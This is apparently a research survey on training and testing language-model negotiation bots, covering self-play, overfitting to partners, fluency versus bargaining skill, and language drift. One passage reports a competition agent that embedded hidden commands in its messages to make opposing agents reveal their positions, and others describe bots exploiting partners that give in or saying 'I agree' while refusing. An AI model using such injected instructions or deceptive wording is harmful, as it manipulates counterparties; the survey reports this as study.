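Nearly all of the improvement came from reaching agreement more often. The agreement rate rose from 6.8% to 96.4% in self-play and from 13.3% to 76.5% with people. Dividing the average scores by these rates gives about 6 points per agreed game in self-play, both before and after training. With people, the score per agreed game rose from about 6.0 to about 6.4.

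Liao and colleagues checked this by correlating scores with people against the number of training rounds completed. The correlation was 0.29 with all games included and −0.04 with the failed games removed.

The model mostly learned to follow the rules. Before training, it submitted malformed proposals, invented items and contradicted what it had just agreed. GPT-4, used as a checker, found false or inconsistent statements in 27% of messages before training and 6% after. There was little sign that the model's tactics had improved, since only 49% of its games with people after training ended in a Pareto-optimal deal. The conversations also got shorter and used fewer different words. Liao and colleagues suggest this happened because long arguments failed more often, so the filter that kept only above-average games removed them.

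They offer two explanations for why self-play transferred to people this time. Ten rounds may be too few for a model to overfit to itself, and a language model trained on many people's writing may behave like a varied group of partners. A simpler reason is that following the rules helps with any partner, while repeating a demand helps only with one that gives in.

A further experiment suggests that the transfer was fragile. Liao and colleagues first trained GPT-3.5 on games that GPT-4 had played with itself, then trained it through self-play. After two rounds of self-play, the model scored 5.8 both with itself and with people. After a third round, it scored 5.6 with itself but only 3.6 with people, a drop that the self-play score alone would not have revealed.

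The strictly competitive version, in which a player's reward is its own points minus its partner's, did even worse. Each player had to submit a private list of the items it would take, but the model learned to list the items its *partner* should take. Agreement in self-play still improved, because two copies that both do this submit matching lists. People list their own items, however, and about 95% of games with people failed in preliminary tests.

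This is the zero-sum version, where theory favours self-play. But self-play's guarantee against losing adds very little here, because a failed game scores zero for both sides, so a bot that never agrees to anything can't lose either.

### Training against another company's model

The 2026 studies mostly use a frozen language model as the training partner. Bergemann and colleagues give three reasons for using a frozen GPT-4.1: the partner doesn't change while the bot learns, the two can't settle into a useless equilibrium by learning together, and GPT-4.1 bargains well enough for the bot to learn from it.

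Bergemann and colleagues built their bots from the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba. They first trained the bots to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself. They then trained them against GPT-4.1, in the roles of both buyer and seller, with a reward for valid commands, consistent offers and their share of the surplus. In 19,200 negotiations, they tested the bots at every stage of training against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which the bots had not been trained against. The table shows results for two of the bots in games where a profitable deal was possible.

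| Stage | 8B buyer's share per deal, GPT-4.1 | o3-mini | 14B seller's deals closed, GPT-4.1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.4% | 11.2% | 97.3% | 94.5% |
| After imitation | 40.8% | 36.1% | 49.3% | 41.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 20.4% | 11.6% | 99.0% | 95.5% |

The bots learned from imitation to hold out for better terms, and the 14B seller lost half its deals as a result. Reinforcement learning then recovered the lost deals but undid the gain in share. After both stages, most measures were within about two percentage points of where they had started.

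Both changes appear against o3-mini as well as GPT-4.1, so overfitting to GPT-4.1 can't be the main explanation. Bergemann and colleagues attribute the changes to the reward. Its surplus component was zero both for walking away and for accepting a loss, so closing a deal never scored worse on that component than leaving.

How often the bot accepts a losing deal does depend on the partner. In games where no price could suit both sides, the untrained 8B seller did so 4% of the time against either opponent. Imitation training cut this to 0.5% or less. After reinforcement learning, the rate returned to 4% against GPT-4.1, the training partner, but rose to 6.5% against o3-mini. Testing against GPT-4.1 alone would have missed that the bot had become worse against o3-mini than it was before any training.

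Liu and colleagues trained their buyer against a seller running on the same Qwen3 model the buyer started from. A program blocked any offer below the seller's cost. This seller would let talks fail, unlike the 2017 partner. Early in training, the buyer learned to open with very low bids, and for a while deals collapsed. It then raised its opening bids, and deals recovered. Later it became more aggressive again but still closed about 90% of deals.

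The trained buyer's reward fell from 0.77 to 0.41 when it faced an unfamiliar seller, GPT-5.4. Much of that drop must come from the seller being a tougher bargainer, because an untrained GPT-5.4 buyer also fell, from 0.40 to 0.18, with the same change of seller. The agreement rate is stronger evidence of overfitting, since it fell from 92% to 75% for the trained buyer but stayed at about 91% for the GPT-5.4 buyer. This is a milder form of what happened in 2017, although the trained buyer still earned more than twice as much as the GPT-5.4 buyer.

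Tabacof and Joglekar checked whether their sellers had overfit to one family of models. The sellers trained against two GPT models and were then tested against two new buyers, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, in 1,152 negotiations per seller. Scores used the same −0.3 to 1 scale as the training reward. Training at the standard learning rate, which sets the size of each update, raised the largest seller's score by 0.078 but did not measurably raise the smallest seller's.

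Raising the smallest seller's learning rate tenfold increased its average score over both buyers by 0.050. But it scored 0.175 more against Terra than against Sonnet 5, while other versions of the same seller had gaps of 0.032 to 0.079. It also started leaking pieces of its formal commands into 91.6% of its messages. The experiment used only one buyer from each family, so it can't show whether the family or the particular model caused the difference. It does show that an average over partners can hide that a gain comes mostly from one of them.

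Two other 2026 papers vary the set-up. In *Breaking the Impasse*, small Qwen3 models train by self-play on games that include trading five kinds of resources, then face outside opponents, including Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* trains a 30-billion-parameter model in a market with several buyers and concludes that such training raises earnings more effectively than using a larger model. Tabacof and Joglekar object that the paper compares a trained model of one size with larger untrained models. In their own tests, the smallest seller scored 0.460 after training at triple the standard learning rate, still below the untrained 12-billion-parameter model's 0.525.

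### Partners for the test

A copy of the bot is the cheapest and easiest test partner to arrange, but testing with one can overstate or understate how well the bot does with people. Liao and colleagues' inverted lists looked fine between copies but failed with people. In the cooperative version of the game, untrained GPT-3.5 scored 0.7 with itself and 4.6 with people, who steered it around its mistakes. A copy is the right partner for testing how two instances of the same product will deal with each other.

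A frozen imitation model is nearly as easy to run, and it at least writes like the people whose negotiations it was trained on. But it accepts deals as readily as they did, or more readily, so it is a poor test of how hard a bot can push. An evaluator could use it to catch broken grammar or failures to record a deal, but shouldn't read much into the points a bot scores against it.

Playing several models against one another shows how a bot's results vary with its opponent. Bergemann and colleagues paired five models from 2025 in every combination of buyer and seller, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 won 67.7% of the surplus against a copy of itself and 88.4% against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

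Even avoiding a loss depended on the opponent. When no price was profitable, GPT-4.1 as seller accepted a loss in 11.5% of its games against o3. Its average over all five buyers was 2.3%, exactly a fifth of that, so it can't have accepted a loss from any of the other four. An evaluation without o3 would have found no such losses.

The choice of partner doesn't always matter this much. When Tabacof and Joglekar ran Claude Sonnet 5 as a seller, it scored 0.518 against itself and 0.513 against Terra. But they had to run both pairings to find this out, and the number of pairings grows with the square of the number of models.

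With a scripted partner, the evaluator knows the rule behind every reply. This let Zhang and colleagues compute the best possible play and measure how far each agent fell short of it. A script can be repeated exactly and costs almost nothing to run, but a bot may learn its particular weakness.

A perfectly rational script has a different problem, because it would accept any final offer better than walking away and so reward the stubbornness that drove people off in 2017. Scripts are also useful in the bot's role, as a baseline. Tabacof and Joglekar acknowledge that they didn't test a seller that makes one offer and waits, so they can't say how much of their trained sellers' scores this simple rule would have achieved.

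A bot meant to bargain with people has to be tested with people. The three 2026 training studies by Bergemann, Liu, Tabacof and their colleagues used only models as bargaining partners, so it is still unknown whether their trained bots would keep their gains with people.

Tests with people need care too. Lewis and colleagues told their testers that they were playing other people, which a company selling a bot usually couldn't do. Liao and colleagues paid their testers by the point, which gave them a reason to stay and bargain, but some still lost deals because they hadn't read a long message to the end.

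Human players are also expensive, so the samples are small. With 100 games per bot, as in Chawla and colleagues' study, each average score has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so a half-point difference between two bots could easily be chance. That sample is probably large enough to detect a drop in agreement from 76% to 57%.

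## Telling fluent language from good bargaining

People can easily mistake a bot's fluency for bargaining skill. Experiments since 2017 have produced fluent bots that concede too much, and repetitive bots that get excellent prices from the few people who finish the negotiation.

### The most human-like bot of 2017

Lewis and colleagues used a measure called perplexity to check how closely their networks matched human writing. The network reads a real negotiation and, before each word, gives a probability to every word that could come next. Perplexity summarises the probabilities it gave to the words people actually wrote:

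perplexity = exp(−average of log p(word))

A network that gave each of those words a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means more human-like language. On the test conversations, the imitation model had a perplexity of 5.47, and the model trained further by self-play had a perplexity of 5.86.

By this measure, the imitation model wrote most like a person. But it compromised too readily, and people outscored it. Much of its fluency came from copying, since 76% of the messages it sent in self-play appeared in the training data.

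A higher perplexity doesn't have to mean worse English. Lewis and colleagues warn that a network may assign human messages a lower probability because it would have made a different move. To support this, they had each bot rank the 2,083 distinct human messages in the test set and checked where the message the person actually sent was ranked. Its average rank was 522nd with the imitation model and 518th with the self-play model. Adding rollouts to the imitation model, so that it ranked messages by the points they should bring in, moved the human message down to 844th. The network was the same, so the drop came from a different choice of what to say rather than from worse English.

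### Haggling over second-hand goods

He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, built bots in which one part chooses the move and another writes the message. They took 1,402 adverts from Craigslist, a classified-advertising site, and paid Mechanical Turk workers to haggle over the prices in 6,682 conversations. Both sides saw the advert and the listing price, and the buyer also had a private target of 50%, 70% or 90% of that price.

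In one conversation, a seller lists a ten-year-old television for $275, and the buyer's target is $192. The buyer asks about its condition and offers $150. The seller suggests $245, with free delivery if the buyer lives nearby. The buyer asks for $225 including delivery, and the seller agrees.

The bots handle a conversation like this in three steps:

1. The parser turns the incoming message into a dialogue act using keyword rules. The first price anyone mentions becomes a "propose" act, a new price becomes "counter", and a sentence starting with a question word becomes "inquire". The buyer's first offer is therefore propose(price=150).
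2. The manager chooses the next act, such as counter(price=245), from the acts so far and the details of the item. It doesn't see the sentences.
3. The generator looks up sentences that people used for the same kind of act at a similar point in a conversation, picks one and fills in the price.

Reward training changes only the manager, so it can't damage the grammar. He and colleagues compared these act-based bots with word-level bots, which go straight from the conversation to the next words, as the 2017 bots did. They trained both kinds to imitate people, then trained copies for reward against a frozen imitation model. One reward was the bot's utility, which for a buyer works out as:

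utility = (L + B − 2P) / (L − B)

Here L is the listing price, B is the buyer's target and P is the agreed price. The buyer's utility is 1 at its target, 0 halfway between the target and the listing price, and −1 at the listing price. The seller's utility is the same number with the sign reversed. For the television, the buyer's utility is about 0.2. If there was no deal, the reward was −1.

Another act-based bot used a hand-written rule for prices. A model of human conversations predicted the kind of act to make next, and the rule set any counteroffer halfway between the two sides' current proposals. The bot rejected offers beyond its limit and accepted all others.

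Mechanical Turk workers then chatted with one of the bots or with another worker. Afterwards they rated, from 1 to 5, whether their partner had shown reasonable human behaviour.

| Bargainer | Utility per deal | Deals closed | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.07 | 91% | 4.3 |
| Word-level, imitation | −0.32 | 75% | 3.0 |
| Word-level, trained for utility | 1.00 | 31% | 1.7 |
| Act-based, imitation | 0.06 | 84% | 3.3 |
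| Act-based, trained for utility | 1.00 | 22% | 2.8 |
| Act-based, with the price rule | 0.23 | 75% | 3.6 |

The word-level bot trained for utility got its ideal price, on average, when it closed a deal, but most people left without one. Three sentences made up 81.6% of everything it wrote. It almost always opened by offering to pick the item up and then named its target price.

Whether the word-level bot bargained worse than the bot with the price rule depends on how a failed negotiation is scored. If failure counts as −1, as it did in training, the word-level bot averages −0.38 and the rule bot −0.08. If failure counts as zero, the word-level bot is ahead, by 0.31 to 0.17. A deal at the halfway price also scores zero, so the second scoring suits a buyer who would be equally happy to pay that price or walk away. Someone who can send the same two lines to fifty sellers might reasonably prefer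 the word-level bot, even though it is repetitive.

Separating the moves from the words didn't make the bot more flexible. The act-based bot trained for utility also kept to its price, though in sentences that people had written, and so it closed even fewer deals. He et al. attribute this to the frozen partner, which often gave in after a few turns of insistence, as the 2017 partner had.

The ratings reflect both the bots' language and their conduct. All the act-based bots used the same set of human sentences, so the drop from 3.3 to 2.8 after training for utility must come mainly from the moves the bot made. The word-level bot's rating fell much further, from 3.0 to 1.7, because its language had also broken down.

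He and colleagues also ran their bots on the game of books, hats and balls. Against people, the word-level bot trained for its own points averaged 2.9 points and had a rating of 1.7. The same kind of bot trained for equal scores averaged 5.7 points and a rating of 3.2, because people accepted most of its offers straight away. For these runs, He and colleagues left out the interleaved imitation updates that Lewis and colleagues had used to protect their bots' English, so the comparison is slightly unfair to word-level training.

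### Reading the moves without the words

Dialogue acts let an evaluator follow the haggling as a short list of moves and prices, which shows who conceded, when and by how much. The evaluator can also replace the manager and keep the generator, so that any change in the results comes from the choice of moves.

The acts leave a lot out. In the television conversation, the last two prices become counter(245) and counter(225). Neither act includes the delivery, which doesn't affect the utility either, so a seller who gave up $20 and agreed to deliver looks the same as one who only gave up $20. The acts also omit appeals to sympathy and claims about an item's condition. An "inform" act records that somebody answered a question, but not what the answer was or whether it was true. The parser also makes crude mistakes. Its rules never count a message containing "no" as agreement, so they miss "no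 problem, that works".

In *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, Yarats and Lewis (2017) had a network learn the codes instead. They used the game of books, hats and balls again and allowed 50 codes for each pool of items. The network had to predict the next message and the likely deal from the codes alone, without the wording of earlier messages. Messages with similar consequences therefore tended to get the same code, even when people had phrased them differently. Reward training then adjusted only the part that chooses the code.

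Yarats and Lewis tested their bots in 1,415 conversations on Mechanical Turk, in which people rated their partner's language from 1 to 5.

| Bot | Score, word-level | Language, word-level | Score, with codes | Language, with codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.30 | 3.56 | 5.42 | 3.68 |
| Self-play | 6.01 | 3.52 | 6.26 | 3.60 |
| Rollouts | 6.99 | 3.43 | 7.45 | 3.55 |

People playing each other averaged 6.64 points and a language rating of 3.85. For both kinds of bot, the order by language is the reverse of the order by score, so an evaluator who picked the best writer would have picked the worst bargainer. But the differences in language are small, and the codes improved both measures in every row. They also reduced repetition. After reward training, the bot with codes repeated a message word for word in 1% of conversations, compared with 12% for a word-level bot trained in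 the 2017 way.

A hand-written code such as counter(225) has an obvious meaning, but a learned code is just a number. The evaluator has to guess its meaning from sample messages, and guess again for every new pool of items.

### Knowing what the other side wants

Large language models write well even without training in bargaining, but they can concede as readily as the 2017 imitation model. Liu and colleagues show two negotiations over a beauty product listed at $70, with a buyer's budget of $56. The untrained buyer opened at $50. When the seller asked for $60, it offered its full $56 and kept none of the surplus. After reward training, the buyer opened at $10, then moved to $25 and $30.

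A model may also understand its partner well without benefiting from it. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate a car purchase with ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. Each agent had its own private weight for every term. Neither agent, one agent or both saw a ranked list of the other side's priorities, and the researchers ran 100 negotiations under each condition. In the scores below, 0 is as good as walking away and 1 is the agent's ideal contract.

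| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the buyer about the seller made no real difference. Telling the seller about the buyer helped the buyer and, if anything, hurt the seller. These results are averages that leave out failed negotiations. If failures count as zero, the seller's average falls from 0.39 to 0.31 when only the seller is informed, and the buyer's stays at about 0.56. By that measure, the information helped neither side, although the extra failures could be partly due to chance.

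The agents had taken in the information. Cosentino and colleagues used a language model to extract each agent's beliefs about its partner from its written reasoning. By the middle of the negotiation, more than 70% of an informed buyer's beliefs matched one of the seller's five main priorities and got its direction right. Informed buyers had these priorities in their prompt, which makes the result less impressive, but agents without the list also did better than chance.

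The agents failed to get concessions in return for their own. When an agent moved towards something it believed its partner wanted, its terms on its own main priorities typically stayed the same or got worse in the same offer. When the two sides wanted different options for the car model, interior, warranty or service package, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who gave way on the model or the interior got almost the same price as sellers who didn't, with an average difference of less than $1,000.

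In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price was strongly related to the first price proposed and only weakly related to how much either agent cared about price. The researchers didn't set the opening prices at random, so this doesn't show how much the opening price itself affected the final price.

The same doubt applies to an older finding. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) had copies of GPT-4 haggle over an object and found a rank correlation of 0.716 between the seller's first price and the final one. But the seller's costs also varied between games, and higher costs would push up both prices. Another result is harder to excuse. When the buyer valued the object at about ten times the seller's cost, the buyer answered the seller's opening price with a *higher* bid in 41% of games.

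Cosentino and colleagues tried to fix the problem with a template. Before each offer, an agent had to name something it would give up and something it wanted in return. The offers looked more like trades, but the deals were no better. For informed agents, the average distance from the nearest Pareto-optimal deal hardly changed, from 0.053 to 0.058, and failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%.

The repeat with DeepSeek-R1 also used a model from 2025, and newer models may do better. In Zhang and colleagues' price haggling test, Claude Opus 4.7 did profit from knowing the other side's hidden state, though a price limit is easier to use than a list of priorities over ten terms.

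### The same house, sold by people and by models

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared how people and four small OpenAI models negotiated the sale of a house. The asking price was $240,000. The buyer could pay up to $235,000 and the seller could accept as little as $225,000, leaving $10,000 of surplus to divide. The human negotiations came from an earlier experiment, and each model played 100 games against itself with similar instructions. One version allowed free text, and another allowed the two sides to exchange only numbers.

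In free text, people's median price was $230,000, the midpoint of the bargaining range. The medians for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini were both $225,000, which left the seller with no gain, and the other two models' medians were $226,300 and $228,500. When negotiators could exchange only numbers, people's median was still $230,000, and no model's median moved by more than $500. Poor phrasing therefore can't explain the models' weak selling.

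Shah and colleagues conclude that the models fixate on one end of the range and can't work out the other side's position. Their prompts could explain some of this more simply. The printed buyer prompts name a target price of $225,000, which happens to be the seller's minimum, so a buyer that kept pressing for that figure may just have been following instructions. This doesn't explain the behavior of the sellers, whose printed prompts gave $240,000 as the asking or preferred price.

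The researchers then varied each side's bargaining power. In one version the buyer had several similar houses to choose from and no hurry to buy, which should have lowered the price. But when the prompts also described the house and listed nearby sales, the median price between two copies of o4-mini was $235,000, the most the buyer could pay, so the buyer gained nothing from its stronger position. Without that background, the median was $225,000, the bottom of the possible range.

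Shah and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 label the tactics in each conversation. Listening and asking sympathetic questions made up 30% of people's tactics and less than 5% of any model's. o4-mini invented an alternative offer 7% of the time, while people did so 3% of the time. The labels agreed only moderately with human judgements, so the prices are stronger evidence.

### When the wording changes the deal

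There is also evidence that a bot's manner affects what it gets. Bianchi and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 split $100 that belonged to the first. With ordinary instructions, the second player almost never got more than half. The researchers then told the second player either to fake desperation and beg, or to be cunning and insult its opponent. Either instruction made it far more likely to get the larger share. Across their games, feigned desperation raised payoffs by as much as 20%. The insulting player came out ahead in 82% of games with a winner, but its average payoff stayed at about $49 because more games ended with nothing for either side.

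These instructions changed the offers as well as the wording. In another of their games, where the second player was a buyer, the cunning buyer they quote mocked the seller's price and opened at 10 units of the game's currency, while the desperate buyer pleaded and asked for a price of 45. Because the offers differed so much, we can't tell how much of the effect came from the tone.

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, studied manner on a much larger scale. They held a competition in which people from around the world wrote prompts for negotiating agents, and every agent bargained with every other. The competition had run more than 180,000 negotiations by the time the results appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where it took place. The first version of the paper covers about 120,000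 negotiations, all with GPT-4o-mini, over a lease, a job offer and the price of a chair.

The researchers had GPT-4.5 score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness and self-interest. Agents with warm prompts reached more deals than colder agents but got less from each one. In the lease and job negotiations, they still earned more overall because they reached more deals. Dominant agents got more from each deal but created less joint value.

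In the transcripts, warm agents thanked their partners more often and dominant agents hedged less. But a prompt that asks for friendliness may also lead the agent to accept worse terms, and nobody assigned the prompts at random. The results are good evidence about which prompts do well with GPT-4o-mini but weaker evidence that polite sentences win deals.

One entry did take more value than any other agent through its words alone. Its messages contained hidden commands that got opposing agents to reveal their bargaining positions, and it then held out for the terms they had revealed. Its opponents' ratings put it in the bottom 4% for how satisfying it was to deal with. The trick only works on a language model that obeys instructions in the text it reads, so the result is very weak evidence of how this agent would do against a person.

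*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of particular phrases. One agent asks another for money, and the analysis controls for which agent was asking and which was holding the money. The share was 23 percentage points larger when messages named a dollar amount, 12 points larger when they expressed gratitude, and 7 points larger when they showed urgency. But naming an amount is a bargaining move as well as a choice of wording. The gratitude result may also reflect reverse causation, since an agent is more likely to say thank you once it has been promised something.

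A cleaner test is to run the same game with and without conversation. When Liang and Xu restricted their agents to numerical offers, the effect varied by model. The buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3% when two copies of GPT-5-mini bargained, but for Google's two stronger models the change favoured sellers. The order of the providers didn't change, with Alibaba's buyers taking the largest share and OpenAI's the smallest.

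The language a model negotiates in can also matter. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) kept the rules and incentives the same and found that models took significantly longer to haggle in Punjabi than in English. *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026) compared English with Korean in 432 negotiations between Qwen agents. Agreement rates differed by about 14 percentage points, though the margin of error extends to zero. Opening offers were similar in both languages, and the gap appeared as the agents made concessions. In these cases, the language seems to change the moves a model makes rather than make the same moves more persuasive.

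To measure persuasion itself, the evaluator has to keep the offers the same and vary only the words. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test by Zhang and colleagues, makes this possible because its scripted partner fixes each offer before a language model words it. The model receives the offer along with a tone (positive, neutral or negative) and a posture (conceding, holding firm or applying pressure). The more revealing wording lowered an agent's surplus by at most 6.3 percentage points, which was small compared with the gap between the best and worst agents.

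## Checking that the words still mean what they meant

An evaluator can compare a bot's tone or tactics only if its words still mean what a person would take them to mean. Training a bot to get better deals can cause language drift, in which its words gradually depart from human grammar, meaning or use.

### Why a good deal doesn't require English

In the game of books, hats and balls, the reward depends only on the splits that the two players record. Suppose two copies of a bot are both learning, and copy A starts to write "ball" when it wants a hat. At first copy B misunderstands, so the records conflict and both copies score zero. Training can fix this by leading copy A back to writing "hat" or by teaching copy B to read "ball" as "hat". Both fixes earn the same points, so the reward does not favour the one that keeps the English meaning.

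Freezing copy B rules out the second fix, because B still interprets "ball" the way the Mechanical Turk workers used it. But freezing B only preserves wording that affects how B responds. If B responds to "I want the hats hats hats" as it would to a normal request, repeating words doesn't lower A's score. A may even learn to repeat words by accident, since the 2017 formula made every word in a high-scoring conversation more likely, including stray repetitions. Imitation updates counteract this because they train the network to predict what people wrote, regardless of the score.

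### The press story of 2017

When Lewis and colleagues let both models learn, the bots' wording moved away from human language, so the researchers froze one model and mixed in imitation updates. In its June 2017 announcement, Facebook added that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating".

Lewis's slides include some garbled output. One bot writes "balls have zero to me" and then "to me" eight more times. The next line is "you i everything else", followed by a row of full stops. Lewis doesn't say which training run produced these lines.

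At the end of July, the press reported this as an emergency. McKay (2017), in *Negotiating chatbots fool users, invent language, raise fears of AI*, quoted a headline saying that Facebook's engineers had panicked and pulled the plug. IBTimes UK's *Facebook shuts down AI experiment after chatbots start speaking in their own language* included robotics professor Kevin Warwick's warning that the same thing could be lethal in military robots, and repeated a claim that the program worked faster without English.

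In fact the researchers had changed a training setting and carried on. Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI after bots invent own language unfolded* (2017) reported that Dhruv Batra, a co-author of the paper, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" for confusing a change to an experiment's parameters with shutting down an AI. Facebook had never released the bots to its users. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) objected that the bots were hardly speaking a language.

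That objection is reasonable, although the phrase about a language of their own came from Facebook. The line about balls is 21 words long, while people averaged 7.6 words per turn, so it was hardly a faster code. The repetitions may have carried information, such as a number of items, or been noise. A researcher could find out by changing the bot's private values and checking whether the number of repetitions changed, but Lewis and colleagues report no such test.

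### Grammar, meaning and use

In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) distinguish three kinds of drift. They studied a game in which a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes and a listener has to pick the right one. Many of the scenes show two children, Mike and Jenny.

- Structural drift is broken grammar. One speaker trained for reward wrote "it is camping camping" and went on repeating the last word.
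- Semantic drift is a change in what a word refers to. Another speaker wrote "the tent is in the tree", using "tree" for the ground.
- Pragmatic drift is a change in how the speaker and its trained partner use a sentence that is still good English. One speaker wrote "Mike has a hat" when this was true of both scenes. The listener that had trained with it picked the right scene anyway, but a person could only guess.

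Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the pair had come to use the sentence for something more specific, such as a yellow hat or a darker picture.

The 2017 bot that combined self-play with rollouts had a pragmatic problem. It often began a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counteroffer, which frustrated people. Lewis and colleagues class this as a coherence error and suggest that it came from the recorded negotiations, where messages beginning with "I agree" often came at the end and the other side rarely kept bargaining. The simulated partner had learned from those recordings, so the phrase probably made it more likely to accept whatever offer came next. A person would take the same phrase as an acceptance of their own offer.

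This kind of drift happened with a frozen training partner, so freezing the partner doesn't prevent it. The bot can still learn how that partner's reactions differ from a person's and exploit the difference. Sounding human doesn't rule out drift either, since Facebook reported that most people didn't realise they were talking to a bot.

Pragmatic drift is the most serious of the three for someone reading transcripts, because it is the hardest to notice. "To me to me to me" is obviously not normal English, and a reader who knows the recorded deal can tell that "ball" has come to mean a hat. But when a bot uses "I agree" to refuse an offer, it looks like an ordinary acceptance. A reader who counts acceptances would record a concession and misjudge the bot's strategy. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes a related failure called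 functional drift, in which an agent agrees to one deal and then carries out a different trade.

### English as a step between French and German

Drift is hard to measure in a negotiation because there is no correct version of a message to compare it with. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) avoided this problem by studying translation instead. One network translated a French picture caption into English, and another translated that English into German.

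The researchers first trained each network separately on ordinary translations, then trained the pair together on new captions. The first network's reward was higher when the second gave a higher probability to the correct German caption. The reward didn't depend on the quality of the English. Each picture had an English caption written by a person, however, so the researchers could measure how much the English had changed. They used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the words and short phrases of a translation match a human version.

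| Joint training | English score | German score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Second network only | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both networks, task reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both, with a reward for likely English | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Both, with rewards for likely English and for matching the picture | 23.7 | 27.9 |

When the networks were trained on the task reward alone, the German improved while the English score fell by more than half. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, the first network's message began "a old teaching black watching on the table table", but the second network still produced a sensible German sentence about an older man in black. One trained model used "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human version had "child", although no training example connected the two words.

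The reward for likely English came from a separate language model. On its own, it restored grammar better than meaning. The network left out details and added stray quotation marks, which are common in the text that language models learn from. The picture reward, which came from a model that matches captions to images, restored some of the lost meaning.

Both remedies kept the English close to human usage and also raised the German score. Lee and colleagues suggest that the extra rewards helped by narrowing the range of codes the networks had to search.

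Lu and colleagues used the same translation game to test a remedy that needs neither pictures nor a separate language model. In seeded iterated learning, the researchers repeat four steps:

1. They copy the current English-writing network, called the student, to make a teacher.
2. They train the teacher with its partner for a short time, using the task reward.
3. The teacher writes English messages for many French captions.
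4. The student learns to imitate those messages for a limited number of steps, and its partner then adapts to it.

The idea is that a student that imitates its teacher only briefly picks up the regular parts of the teacher's language but not its oddities. Training for the task alone raised the German score by 11.3 points but cut the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score at its starting level.

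Lu and colleagues also tried mixing in imitation of human translations, which is close to what Facebook did. With a small weight on imitation, the English drifted. With larger weights, the English score was up to 1.2 points better than with seeded iterated learning, but at the largest weight the German score was 3.6 points worse. A builder who mixes in imitation has to choose how much performance to give up.

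No remedy gave lasting protection. When Lu and colleagues stopped seeded iterated learning partway through and continued with the task reward alone, the English score soon dropped sharply. A bot that passes a language check early in training may fail it later, so an evaluator should test the version that people will use.

### When only the trained listener understands

Comparing messages with human captions can't catch pragmatic drift, because "Mike has a hat" is a good caption. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore tested each speaker with different listeners, including one that had trained with the speaker and a fixed network that had learned from human captions. They also collected 400 answers from people for each speaker. The table shows how often each listener picked the right one of two similar scenes, where guessing would score 50%.

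| Speaker | Listener trained with it | Fixed listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for reward only, with no English | 98% | not tested | 50% |
| Trained on captions only | 77% | 73% | 78% |
| Trained on captions and reward together | 94% | 71% | 71% |
| Caption network left unchanged, reward used to choose among 20 captions | 83% | 84% | 86% |

The speaker trained on captions and reward together did very well with its own listener, but with people it did worse than the speaker that had never trained for the game. The speaker that did best with people kept the caption network fixed and learned only which caption to send. Rollouts also choose among candidate messages without changing the network, but this can't guarantee ordinary usage, since a speaker can still choose a normal sentence and use it for an unusual purpose.

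Lazaridou and colleagues tested this possibility by having a speaker choose among captions that people had written for the target scene. Every message was therefore fluent and true. When training adjusted only the choice of caption, the trained listener scored 88% and people scored 92%. When training also adjusted how both networks processed the pictures, the trained listener's score rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%.

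If these tests also used 400 answers each, the drop for people is just under two standard errors, so it could be chance. People also went from 4 points ahead of the trained listener to 8 points behind it, which is stronger evidence that the pair had come to use ordinary sentences in a private way.

The fixed listener's results were a good guide to how well people would understand a speaker, as long as that listener took no part in training. One type of speaker scored 81% with both the fixed listener and people when it trained with a different listener. In a further experiment, it trained with the fixed listener instead and scored 93% with that listener but 86% with people. People understood it better than before, but the fixed listener's score was now too high to be a good estimate of how well they did.

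### Whether bargainers use the messages at all

The networks in these games have a reason to make themselves understood because they share a goal, but bargainers have less reason to because they can lose points by revealing what they want. Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, studied networks that negotiated how to divide peppers, cherries and strawberries, with each network valuing the items privately. The networks started with no English and could send non-binding messages made of arbitrary symbols. In some versions they could also see each other's formal offers.

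Self-interested networks, trained to maximize their own points, did not benefit from the free messages. They achieved 75% of the best joint value when messages were their only way to communicate, and 77% when they couldn't communicate at all. Most of their messages repeated a single symbol. Cooperative networks, trained to maximize the joint total, improved from 95% to 99% when they could send messages.

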